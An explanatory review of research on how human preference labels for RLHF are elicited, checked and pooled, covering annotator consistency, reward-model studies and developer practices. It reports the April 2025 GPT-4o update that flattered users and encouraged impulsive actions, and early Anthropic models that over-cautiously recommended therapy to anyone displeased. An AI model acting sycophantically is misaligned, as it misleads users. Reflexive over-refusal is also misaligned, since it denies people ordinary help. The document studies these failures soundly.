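A language model is a more flexible substitute because it can take the new instructions as input. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support people's control over their own choices, compares OpenAI's o3 model with 468 people who rated 900 replies. o3's ratings agreed with the average human rating better than individual people's ratings agreed with the average of the others (0.583 against 0.320, where 1 is perfect agreement).

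This is a reason to use o3 to predict an average rating. Simulating an intervention is harder, because the model must also make individual people's mistakes and respond to new wording as they would. A model whose ratings are closer to the average than most people's is, in that respect, unlike a typical annotator. If a new question changed o3's ratings, researchers would still need to test it on people to find out whether it had the same effect on them.

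### Experts with more time or tools

Many hidden answers are judgments made by careful people. For the passages Wen and colleagues used, groups of three to five people with no time limit had decided which answers were correct. This method makes sense when people can use the extra time to check the text. A reader who spends more time on a poem may form a more considered opinion, but another careful reader may still disagree.

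Some questions are too broad for any one expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using "complementary labels", which identify a wrong answer without giving the right one. A heart specialist might be unable to name a patient's illness but still be able to rule out a heart attack. In the simplest case, a question has K options, one of them correct, and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. Then

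model's accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of questions where the model chose the option that the expert ruled out

With four options, a model that chooses the ruled-out option 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70%. The method lets experts check harder tasks, but it still requires one option to be right, so it doesn't work for tasks like writing a condolence letter, which have no single correct answer.

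In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use "open-ended" to include tasks that can be checked but are expensive to check. To reduce a language model's false claims, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, decide which claims were false. They then trained small programs to predict those verdicts from the first model's internal activity and used the predictions as a reward, at about a ninetieth of the cost of Gemini's checks.

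The trained model made 58% fewer false claims when it ran with a system that flagged doubtful claims and prompted it to correct them. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model itself being more accurate. However, the experiment did not change how people were asked for their judgements, and the task had facts to check.

#### What "gold" means in the Skywork comparison

Liu and colleagues come closer to testing a change in how preferences are elicited. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, produced the "gold" labels. For each pair of replies, the annotators saw a list of desirable qualities and a guideline written for that pair, both drafted by language models. They could use search engines and language models, and had to search when a claim needed checking, but they made the final decision themselves. The resulting labels will usually be right on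 objective questions, but on subjective ones they record how this team applied its guidelines.

The researchers later relabelled the gold pairs in other ways and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones.

| Who labelled the pairs | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
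| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, also shown similar pairs with gold labels | 93% | 84% |

Language models with human curation agreed with the gold labels more often than people working alone did, by 6 points on objective pairs and 1 point on subjective ones. Part of the gain on objective pairs was to be expected, since the annotators had used similar tools to produce the gold labels. The subjective pairs were also easier than they might sound, because the team prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded any where the annotator couldn't decide which reply was better.

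In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how the information and tools given to human annotators affected the reward model. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two replies. For the second, they also had the qualities and guidelines, and for the third, they used the full procedure, including search and language models. The researchers trained a reward model on each set and averaged its scores across a range of benchmarks. From a starting score of 71.0, the average rose by 0.4 points with the first set, 1.1 with the second and 3.2 with the third.

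The sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.7-point advantage of adding guidelines could be mostly chance. The larger gain from the full procedure is more convincing. Better working conditions for annotators seem to have produced a better reward model, at least on these benchmarks.

It is less clear whether they also produced a better chatbot. When the team used its reward models to train language models, the best reward model led to higher average scores than the strongest earlier one they tried, 40.9 against 34.4 with one language model and 52.3 against 49.0 with another. But the team's reward models had learned from 26 million pairs, most of which no person had checked, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the annotation procedure. A reward model's benchmark score isn't reliable evidence either. Liu and colleagues found that a rise from about 80 to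 over 90 on RewardBench, the best-known benchmark, did not consistently bring gains on other tests. They also cite studies in which RewardBench scores had a weak or even inverse relationship with how well the reward model worked in use.

### From checkable facts to matters of taste

Whether a gain on checkable questions carries over to condolence letters depends on how the intervention produced it. If it made people read both replies to the end, it should help with letters too, because a hurried reader can miss a tactless last line as easily as a wrong date. It will do little for letters if it worked by getting people to look up facts, since letters contain hardly any to check.

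The figures in the Skywork table fit this distinction. Switching from people alone to curated language models, which are good at checking facts, helped mainly on objective pairs. The similar pairs with gold labels added 6 points on objective pairs and 7 on subjective ones. They probably taught the models which standard the team was applying, and knowing that is as useful for judging tone as for checking facts.

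But on subjective pairs, a gain of this kind may only mean that annotators agree more with the team. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators follow set qualities and guidelines instead of giving their own preferences, and that minority preferences may be lost as a result. If annotators learned the team's standard in the same way, their labels would match the gold ones better even when they preferred the other reply.

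A habit of fact-checking could even make judgements of taste worse. In a made-up example, an annotator compares two condolence letters. They give letter A 2 points for being warmer than letter B, but subtract half a point because A gives the wrong year for a holiday with the deceased. A leads by 1.5 points, so the annotator chooses it with probability 0.82. After a week of practice on factual questions, they subtract 3 points for the wrong year instead. B now leads by 1 point, and the probability that they choose A falls to 0.27. The same change might have made their labels on factual questions more accurate, in which case an experimenter who tested only those questions would have recommended the training.

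An intervention could improve the average over many tasks while harming every judgement of a letter or poem, because such writing can be a small share of the data. About 75% of the pairs that Liu and colleagues classified were objective, and only 4% of their data was creative writing.

Researchers can learn something about how an intervention works using tasks with checkable answers. They could test the same intervention on factual questions with and without access to a search engine. They could also include replies that contradict themselves, since a careful reader can catch a contradiction without knowing any facts. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, there were 72 cases where participants were right and the model had been wrong. In 40 of them, participants had gotten the model to contradict itself, combined what they learned from several questions, or both. An intervention that made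 people better at noticing contradictions would have a reasonable chance of helping them judge a letter that offers comfort in one paragraph and takes it back in the next.

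## Studies of people judging language-model answers with no right answer

When a question has no right answer, researchers can check whether people give the same judgment twice and whether a different procedure changes it. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should run such checks before pooling labels, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. It cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions again months later.

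Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to language models and rated the replies on a 100-point scale. Each row shows one person's ratings of the same reply on different occasions.

| Type of response | Example | Ratings | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no opinion behind the answer) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
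| Constructed preference (formed while answering) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact (a misreading or confusion about the task) | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

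Ghafouri and colleagues think many comparisons express genuine preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better. They worry more about judgements that involve values, such as whether a reply is harmful or evasive.

To tell the types apart, they propose repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of two replies, and comparing a person's answers on different items that involve the same value. They estimate that repeating 5% of a task with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

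### Rating the same thing twice

The researchers searched PRISM for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In an appendix, they report a rate of 55% for 43,933 pairs at the same level of similarity, which is hard to reconcile with the 20%.

The 20% is also a poor measure of instability. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the other 71, the person may have liked one reply better.

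The researchers also required that the replies come from the same language model, which left 44 pairs. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Since they had selected only ratings that disagreed, these counts don't show how common each type is among annotators' responses in general.

The researchers relied on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the text to classify the ratings, so they counted all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Of another 18 cases, which involved opinions, values or tasks such as writing, they counted none as non-attitudes and 13 as constructed preferences. This suggests that constructed preferences are the bigger concern for condolence letters and poems.

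Some of the disagreement may also have been reasonable, because the researchers matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but not the earlier conversation. In one case, the model agreed to change the topic during a discussion of slavery, and the same person rated this reply 90 once and 59 another time. They may have welcomed the change at one point and resented it at another.

To study the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a request for a plan to increase its power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

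For two prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, yet the average moved only from 48.2 to 49.3. If the wording influenced people, it raised some ratings and lowered others by similar amounts. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between one rating and the next. The average ratings for the reactor prompts differed by 15 points, but some people may have seen a real difference between overriding controls and increasing power.

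### What happened when the inconsistent annotators left

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and raised mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Both figures need correcting or at least explaining.

The 13.2-point gap is between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that, 6.6 points.

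The 18.6% is harder to trace. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts or the combined count of 28 out of about 150, so it may include prompts whose verdict changed when the consistent annotators were left out. The researchers also don't compare these results with drawing from a random half of the annotators, which would probably reverse some close verdicts too.

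The measure of inconsistency has a deeper problem. Because PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, the researchers grouped different prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from the same number of their ratings picked at random

They interpret a value near 1 as a sign of weak or no preferences. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one person rates five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, because the requests range from a chief executive's old university to a stranger's home address. Another person rates the same prompts 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95. If random selections of either person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the first person scores 1 and the second about 0.01. The first person would appear to answer at random, although they may have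 distinguished between the prompts more carefully.

This could also explain why the more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues take the correlation (−0.65) as evidence that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness. The correlation could equally mean that people who treat everything on a sensitive theme as harmful score well on this measure. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

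### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Even a perfect test of consistency would miss important errors. If a developer asks which reply is more helpful, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Each could still give the same answer whenever a question is repeated. Ghafouri and colleagues note that their checks cannot detect this, and suggest interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

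An annotator who always picks the longer reply would also be perfectly consistent. A filter for consistency would keep that annotator and remove someone who changed their mind about a difficult letter because they felt torn between honesty and kindness.

This matters when developers pay people for consistency. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind the Skywork reward models) studies how a company could check and pay annotators when there is no correct label. In its model, an annotator considers some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest, and the company wants to know how often the annotator is careful.

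The usual way to check whether an annotator is careful is to compare their labels with an expert's, but this works badly if tastes vary. If careful annotators agree with the expert on 60% of pairs, someone who flips a coin on half the pairs and is careful on the rest will agree on 55%. That gap would be twice its standard error only after nearly 400 checks.

Now suppose the company shows people the same pairs twice, and a careful annotator always makes the same choice. The half-careful one would repeat 62.5% of their answers, so about seven repeated pairs would be enough to reach the same standard. The advantage of repeating pairs would shrink on close calls, where careful people also change their minds, or if people remembered their earlier answers.

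Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare two ways of paying for measured quality, a bonus for passing a threshold and pay that rises steadily with the score. They measure how much worse off the company is than if it could observe quality directly. With n checked labels, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for the rising pay. If n is large enough for these formulas to be accurate, going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with the bonus and to 25% with the rising pay.

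These results are useful to a company worried about tired or careless annotators. But quality here means the share of pairs that someone considers carefully, and an annotator who always picks the longer reply would earn full pay under either scheme. An elicitation intervention could likewise have raised consistency by teaching people a shortcut like this.

### Ratings, choices and the knowledge that an AI is learning

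People sometimes rank two options differently depending on whether they choose between them or rate each one. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher rating. PRISM and PluriHarms use ratings, but RLHF often relies on choices between two replies, so unstable ratings don't necessarily mean that the choices used for training are unstable.

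For example, someone might rate two condolence letters 90 and 80 on a generous day and 60 and 50 on a strict one. Each rating falls by 30 points, but the person would choose the same letter both times. If the ratings were instead 71 and 70 one day and 70 and 71 the next, each would change by only one point, but the person would choose a different letter.

Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people to test the effect of wording. They reworded two prompts from PluriHarms without changing what the prompts requested. The average rating moved by about 18 points across the two pairs, and the shift was significant for one of them (p = 0.025). They also report that only about 13% of participants, or two people, moved by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with that average. The survey also asked how much people liked an answer and how much they preferred it, a change in wording much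 like those in the grid-world experiment, but the researchers report results only for the harm prompts.

There is better evidence that people answer differently when they know an AI will learn from them, although it comes from a bargaining game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people respond to 24 proposals that offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the proposals came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training.

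The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $1 to $3 (p = 0.01). The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, calculated from the published test. The groups treated fair offers alike. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents. In a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only other people would encounter the AI.

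Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, in which participants rejected more unfair offers when told their responses would train an AI. The researchers then invited participants to play again, this time telling them that their responses would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

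It is less clear why people changed their behaviour. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Some would make those proposals themselves, so by accepting low offers they could earn money now and teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. They rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers think this shows that people relied more on intuition than on calculation. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis press release about the 2024 study, Kool says participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

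A chatbot annotator who knows what the labels are for might similarly choose the reply they think chatbots should give everyone over the one they would enjoy most themselves. The size of the effect in a bargaining game is weak evidence of how often this happens with letters or poems. But participants kept answering differently after the reason for doing so had gone. If trained annotators do the same, it is harder to claim that training changed only how they express their values.

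### If people form the judgement while answering

Distinguishing people's values from how they express them assumes that the values exist before people are asked about them. Psychologists who study constructed preferences doubt that this is always true. They think people often have many relevant considerations in mind but no finished ranking, and build a judgement from whichever considerations the situation makes prominent.

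Suppose someone repeatedly compares two condolence letters, one warmer and the other better written. Each time, either warmth or style comes to mind, and they choose by that quality alone. If warmth comes to mind 75% of the time, they choose the warmer letter 75% of the time. The other 25% of their choices aren't errors, because they have no fixed overall ranking of the letters.

Their labels still have some value, because the 75% is a stable tendency that a developer could measure by asking several times or by asking many similar people. Under the logistic formula, it corresponds to a lead of 1.1 for the warmer letter. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable, provided the variation reflects considerations that matter and not, for example, the order of the replies.

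If the developer instead asks which letter shows better craft, warmth might come to mind only 40% of the time, and the warmer letter now trails by 0.4. This tendency could be just as stable as the first, and the person may care about warmth and style exactly as much as before. The developer can measure how people tend to answer each question, but has to decide which question's answers to train on. If there was no fixed reward before either question was asked, the developer can't choose between them by checking which wording leaves the reward unchanged.

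Some interventions would still be easier to defend than others. A developer could ask people to consider both warmth and style before choosing, so that their answers depend less on what happens to come to mind. Many people would probably accept this as a better way to judge. But the developer would be choosing which qualities people consider, and leaving out honesty could change which letter wins.

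The problem also affects only some pairs. If one letter is both warmer and better written, the person will choose it whichever quality comes to mind.

### Pairs on which the principles disagree

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives a way to sort pairs of replies by how much discretion annotators have, meaning how free they are to decide how to apply a set of principles. If every principle favours the same reply, the principles are in consensus and annotators have no discretion. If some principles favour one reply and some the other, annotators must decide which to prioritise. If the principles favour neither reply, annotators can choose freely, and the principles don't explain their choice.

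For condolence letters, the principles might be to comfort the reader and to be truthful. A developer could partially check an intervention using pairs of letters where both principles favour the same one. If training made people choose the less comforting and less truthful letter more often, something would have gone wrong. This check wouldn't cover pairs where comfort and truth conflict, which is where most of the interesting disagreement lies.

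On those pairs, the developer could measure how the intervention changed people's priorities. Suppose annotators chose the more comforting letter in 70% of conflicts before training and 45% afterwards. To describe the training as teaching people to compare letters more carefully, the developer would then have to explain why truth had gained so much weight. Someone would still have to judge which letter each principle favours, and people may dispute that judgement.

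*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* also points out that developers can reduce discretion by changing the principles or the pairs. A rule that truth always comes first would settle every conflict between the two principles. Annotators would probably agree more, but only because the developer had made the choice for them. Removing the conflicting pairs would also raise agreement, but the reward model would lose evidence about how to trade comfort against truth.

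### Whose judgement the label should express

Whether such a rule improves the labels depends on the role annotators play. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators can *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have *authority* to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the wider population. The last two columns of the table apply this distinction to elicitation interventions.

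| Role of the annotators | What would count as better labels | Training them to follow the developer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Closer agreement with the designers' own verdicts | Appropriate |
| Evidence about facts | Greater accuracy | Appropriate if it makes the pooled verdict more accurate |
| Evidence about a community's views | A more faithful picture of those views | Distorts the picture |
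| Authority | Decisions that representative people understand and have made themselves | Takes the decision away from them |

If annotators are there to apply the designers' judgement, it doesn't matter much that training replaces the annotators' own. Designers can label a sample and measure whether training makes annotators agree with those labels more often. This is the closest an open-ended task comes to having an assigned reward. The check is only as reliable as the designers' labels, which may also change from day to day, so designers should label some pairs twice.

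On questions of fact, training can make every annotator more accurate and still make their pooled verdict less accurate. If three people are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. Suppose training raises each person's accuracy to 75% but teaches them all the same rule, so that they make the same mistakes. Their majority verdict is then right only 75% of the time. A developer who wants evidence from several people should therefore measure the accuracy of their pooled verdict as well as their individual accuracy.

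If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, training people to apply the developer's rule defeats the purpose, just as coaching respondents would ruin an opinion poll. Helping them read both replies or understand the question would be less of a problem. Coyne also notes that high agreement between annotators is a good sign when they are extending the designers' judgement or reporting facts, but developers shouldn't expect it when the annotators represent a divided population. An intervention that made everyone agree might hide the differences the developer wanted to measure.

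The limits on training annotators are strictest when they have authority. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have agreed to respect their decisions. These annotators may need information about the consequences of their choices, but it is up to them how much weight to give comfort or truth. The grid-world participants who applied the partial return rule without much agreeing with it would represent their own views poorly.

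Rewording a question can change the annotators' role. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?", which asks people to extend the designers' judgement, and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?", which asks them to decide. Telling people that their answers will train an AI system has a similar effect. The extra concern for fairness that Treiman and colleagues observed might be welcome to a developer who wants annotators to decide how a chatbot treats everyone, but it would be a bias if the developer wants to know which replies people enjoy.

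These studies are good evidence that labels depend on the procedure, and that some people's labels are unstable even when the procedure stays the same. They can't show that a new procedure produces better labels, because a drop from 75% to 40% in the share of labels favouring the warmer letter could be an improvement in one role and a distortion in another.

Coyne recommends that developers split annotation into separate dimensions and choose the annotators' role in each. For a condolence letter, developers could ask trained checkers whether the dates are right, apply their own policy on what a chatbot may say about a suicide, and let a representative group decide how to weigh comfort against candour. This would let them train the checkers intensively without teaching the representative group what to value.

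## What deployed systems show

Some developers already have annotators judge different qualities in separate tasks. For Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, annotators judged helpfulness in one task and safety in another, each with its own guidelines. They wrote a prompt, chose between two replies and said whether the chosen one was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. In the safety task, Meta asked annotators to write prompts that might provoke a harmful reply, and they also recorded how many of the two replies were safe. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in all.

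These details come from *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which surveys public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Meta explained that separate tasks let it guide annotators better, and that having them choose between two replies allowed for more varied prompts. Neither reason is evidence that the labels were better, and Chalkidis reports no control group that answered a single combined question. Developers change how they elicit preferences whenever they write guidelines or split a question, but they rarely publish a comparison with annotators who worked without the change. The Skywork team's test of three annotation procedures is an exception.

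Meta changed the preference model as well as the question it asked annotators. When annotators said that one reply was much better, the loss became small only at a larger score difference in that reply's favor. With a margin of 1, for example, a score difference of 2 counts as 1, so the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31.

### How developers choose and instruct annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers about which replies were better and which content was sensitive. This makes sense if annotators are meant to apply the researchers' judgement, but it makes later agreement between the two groups weak evidence that the guidelines worked. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Labels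 for the same replies under both instructions would have shown how much the instruction changed the contractors' choices.

Anthropic gave its early annotators more freedom. According to Chalkidis, it mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. For harmlessness, it asked them to provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful of two replies. The conversation then continued from the reply they picked.

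Asking people to pick the more harmful of two replies gives the same information as asking for the less harmful one, but the question also determined which conversations Anthropic collected. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early models that gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. The researchers thought their data collection was part of the cause, because after the first turn the models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looked like. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Since no control group picked the less harmful reply, nobody knows whether changing the question would have worked as well.

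In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examine OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and argue that RLHF combines survey research with content moderation. They find that current pipelines, judged as surveys, fall short on construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure), on defining whose views they represent, and on combining and interpreting the answers. The InstructGPT contractors, for instance, did not represent everyone who would use a chatbot, since about three-quarters were under 35 and 90% had a degree. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model with a specific group's preferences.

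Content moderators, by contrast, are supposed to follow a policy, so it is normal to tell them what counts as good. The same annotator training can therefore be appropriate for moderation but bad practice in a survey. D'Alonzo and colleagues object that the moderation policy becomes embedded in the model, where outsiders struggle to examine it.

Ordinary training may also have more room for improvement than the grid-world studies suggest, because the trainees in those studies practised with feedback. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), teaching material for survey researchers, says that trainees are commonly given a PDF of instructions, with no feedback or chance to ask questions, and then start real work immediately, with quality checked only afterwards.

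Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the leading developers do better. Chalkidis found that most of the available detail came from early projects, while later documents focus on benchmark results and new capabilities. According to the Claude 3 and Claude 4 documents, outside platforms manage the workers who select preferred outputs. The Gemma reports contain almost nothing about how Google chose or prepared its raters.

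### A search assistant with a two-step interface

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, describe an annotation interface in unusual detail. They built it for the AI search feature of RedNote, a Chinese social platform. The feature writes an answer from posts and web pages.

Annotators see the user's query, the candidate answers, the model's analysis of what the user wants and the sources it retrieved. They first score each answer separately on basic requirements such as factual grounding, safety and format. Then they compare the answers side by side and rank them overall. Checking each answer first could help annotators notice errors, and could also make them give those errors more weight in the ranking than they normally would.

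Wu and colleagues use two groups of annotators to keep them from trusting the automatic scoring system too readily. One group scores the query and answer without seeing the system's reasoning, while the other sees the reasoning and its citations, which can help people catch subtle fabrications. Senior experts settle disagreements between the groups.

The company uses the labels to calibrate language-model judges, which then score answers during training. The reward is

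reward = B × U

where B is a geometric mean of the scores on basic requirements, slightly adjusted to avoid zeros, and U is a weighted average of scores for qualities such as usefulness and brevity. Wu and colleagues call the basic requirements non-negotiable, but the penalty is milder than that suggests. They list nine, and if all nine count in B, an answer that completely fails one and passes the others keeps 60% of its reward. With full marks for U, it would beat a flawless answer with half marks. The researchers settled this trade-off by choosing the formula, whatever the annotators would have preferred.

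The finished system's scores put 86% of 2,800 pairs in the same order as the experts had, compared with 71% for a reward model that reasons before scoring and 72% for one that writes a grading rubric for each query. In a randomised test on live traffic, the share of sessions in which users spent more than five seconds on the answer rose by 1.03%, and the rate at which they immediately searched again fell by 2.81%.

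These results don't test the interface. The researchers used the same 40,000 labelled samples to calibrate their own system and to train the competing reward models, so the 86% reflects how they used the labels rather than how they collected them. The live test compared the new model with one that had no reinforcement learning. To test the interface, they would have needed some annotators to rank the answers without scoring them first.

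Wu and colleagues came closer to an experiment with the blind and assisted groups. If they assigned people to the groups at random, comparing the groups' scores would show how much the extra information changed people's judgements. Senior experts could also have re-examined a sample of cases without knowing which group gave which score. But Wu and colleagues don't report how often the groups disagreed or which group the experts sided with.

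### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

User metrics like RedNote's can also improve when a model gets worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

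OpenAI had changed several things, including how the model used memory and recent data, and had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 3 points and a flattering one 2, while the thumbs signal gives them 1 and 3. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the candid reply scores higher, 3.2 to 2.6. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, 3.8 to 3.6, although neither signal's scores have changed.

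Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI says such trials use measures like thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing. OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

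Late on Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then announced that behaviour problems, including those of personality and reliability, could block a release even when user metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try models early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it was revising how it collected feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

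This episode is good evidence against judging success by user approval alone. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rewarded replies that users liked, and the trial then measured, among other things, whether users liked the replies. If approval is a poor training signal, measuring approval again is unlikely to reveal the problem. A developer who used thumbs ratings to test a new question for annotators could likewise mistake a more flattering chatbot for a better one.

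This case provides much less evidence about elicitation interventions, because OpenAI did not test a new question or train people to answer differently. It added users' thumbs ratings as a source of feedback alongside other changes, so even the effect of those ratings is uncertain. People who click a thumb may also judge differently from paid annotators who have guidelines and time to compare replies.

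We can't tell from this episode how reliable the testers' impressions are, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Their unease is therefore not enough to support asking trained people who know the company's principles.

### Users as annotators

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies and asks them to choose one. Users know what they wanted from their own prompts, but they have no particular reason to choose carefully. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that the usual checks don't work here, because a company can't choose users' prompts or require them to judge the same pair twice.

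They propose generating the two replies with different models, one of them stronger. A careful user should prefer the stronger model's reply more often than a careless one does. If μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins among careful people, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

P(user picks the stronger model's reply) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

If a fully attentive user picks the stronger model's reply 70% of the time, a half-attentive user picks it 60% of the time and a careless one 50%. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among users, then infers each user's level from their choices. The company keeps the labels of attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained models.

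The method doesn't need the correct answer for any individual pair, but it requires μ, the probability that a fully attentive user picks the stronger model. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or have an attentiveness of only 0.2 with μ at 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is the same for everyone and suggest that engineers or language experts estimate it from a few tens of labels. If 50 labels gave an estimate of 0.7, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.57 and 0.83, and the same user's attentiveness could then be anything from 0.3 to 1.

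This uncertainty matters less if the company only wants to rank users, because a different μ would not change their order. But the company still needs enough choices from each user. The gap between a careful and a careless user reaches twice its standard error after about 25 comparisons if μ is 0.7, and after about 100 if μ is 0.6.

A greater concern is that the formula treats unusual taste as carelessness. Someone who prefers short, blunt replies might choose the weaker model 90% of the time. Random choices are very unlikely to produce that rate, but since η can't be negative, the best fit is an attentiveness of zero and the company would discard the labels. If the supposedly stronger model were more flattering and most people liked that, the filter could remove the users who objected. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ varies, which would help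 only if people with similar tastes ended up in the same group.

User comparisons also make it unusually easy to test elicitation methods. A company could show a reworded question to a random subset of users and see whether the rewording changed their choices, but it couldn't tell from this whether the choices were better.

### How much training still rests on human comparisons

Human comparisons were still an important part of training at OpenAI in 2026. In March, Sodhi, Li and colleagues wrote in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026) that the company's reward models learn from "millions of human preference judgments". They tried to find out what two of these models had learned, one from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. For each, another language model wrote and revised rubrics until a judge using the rubrics agreed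 as closely as possible with the reward model.

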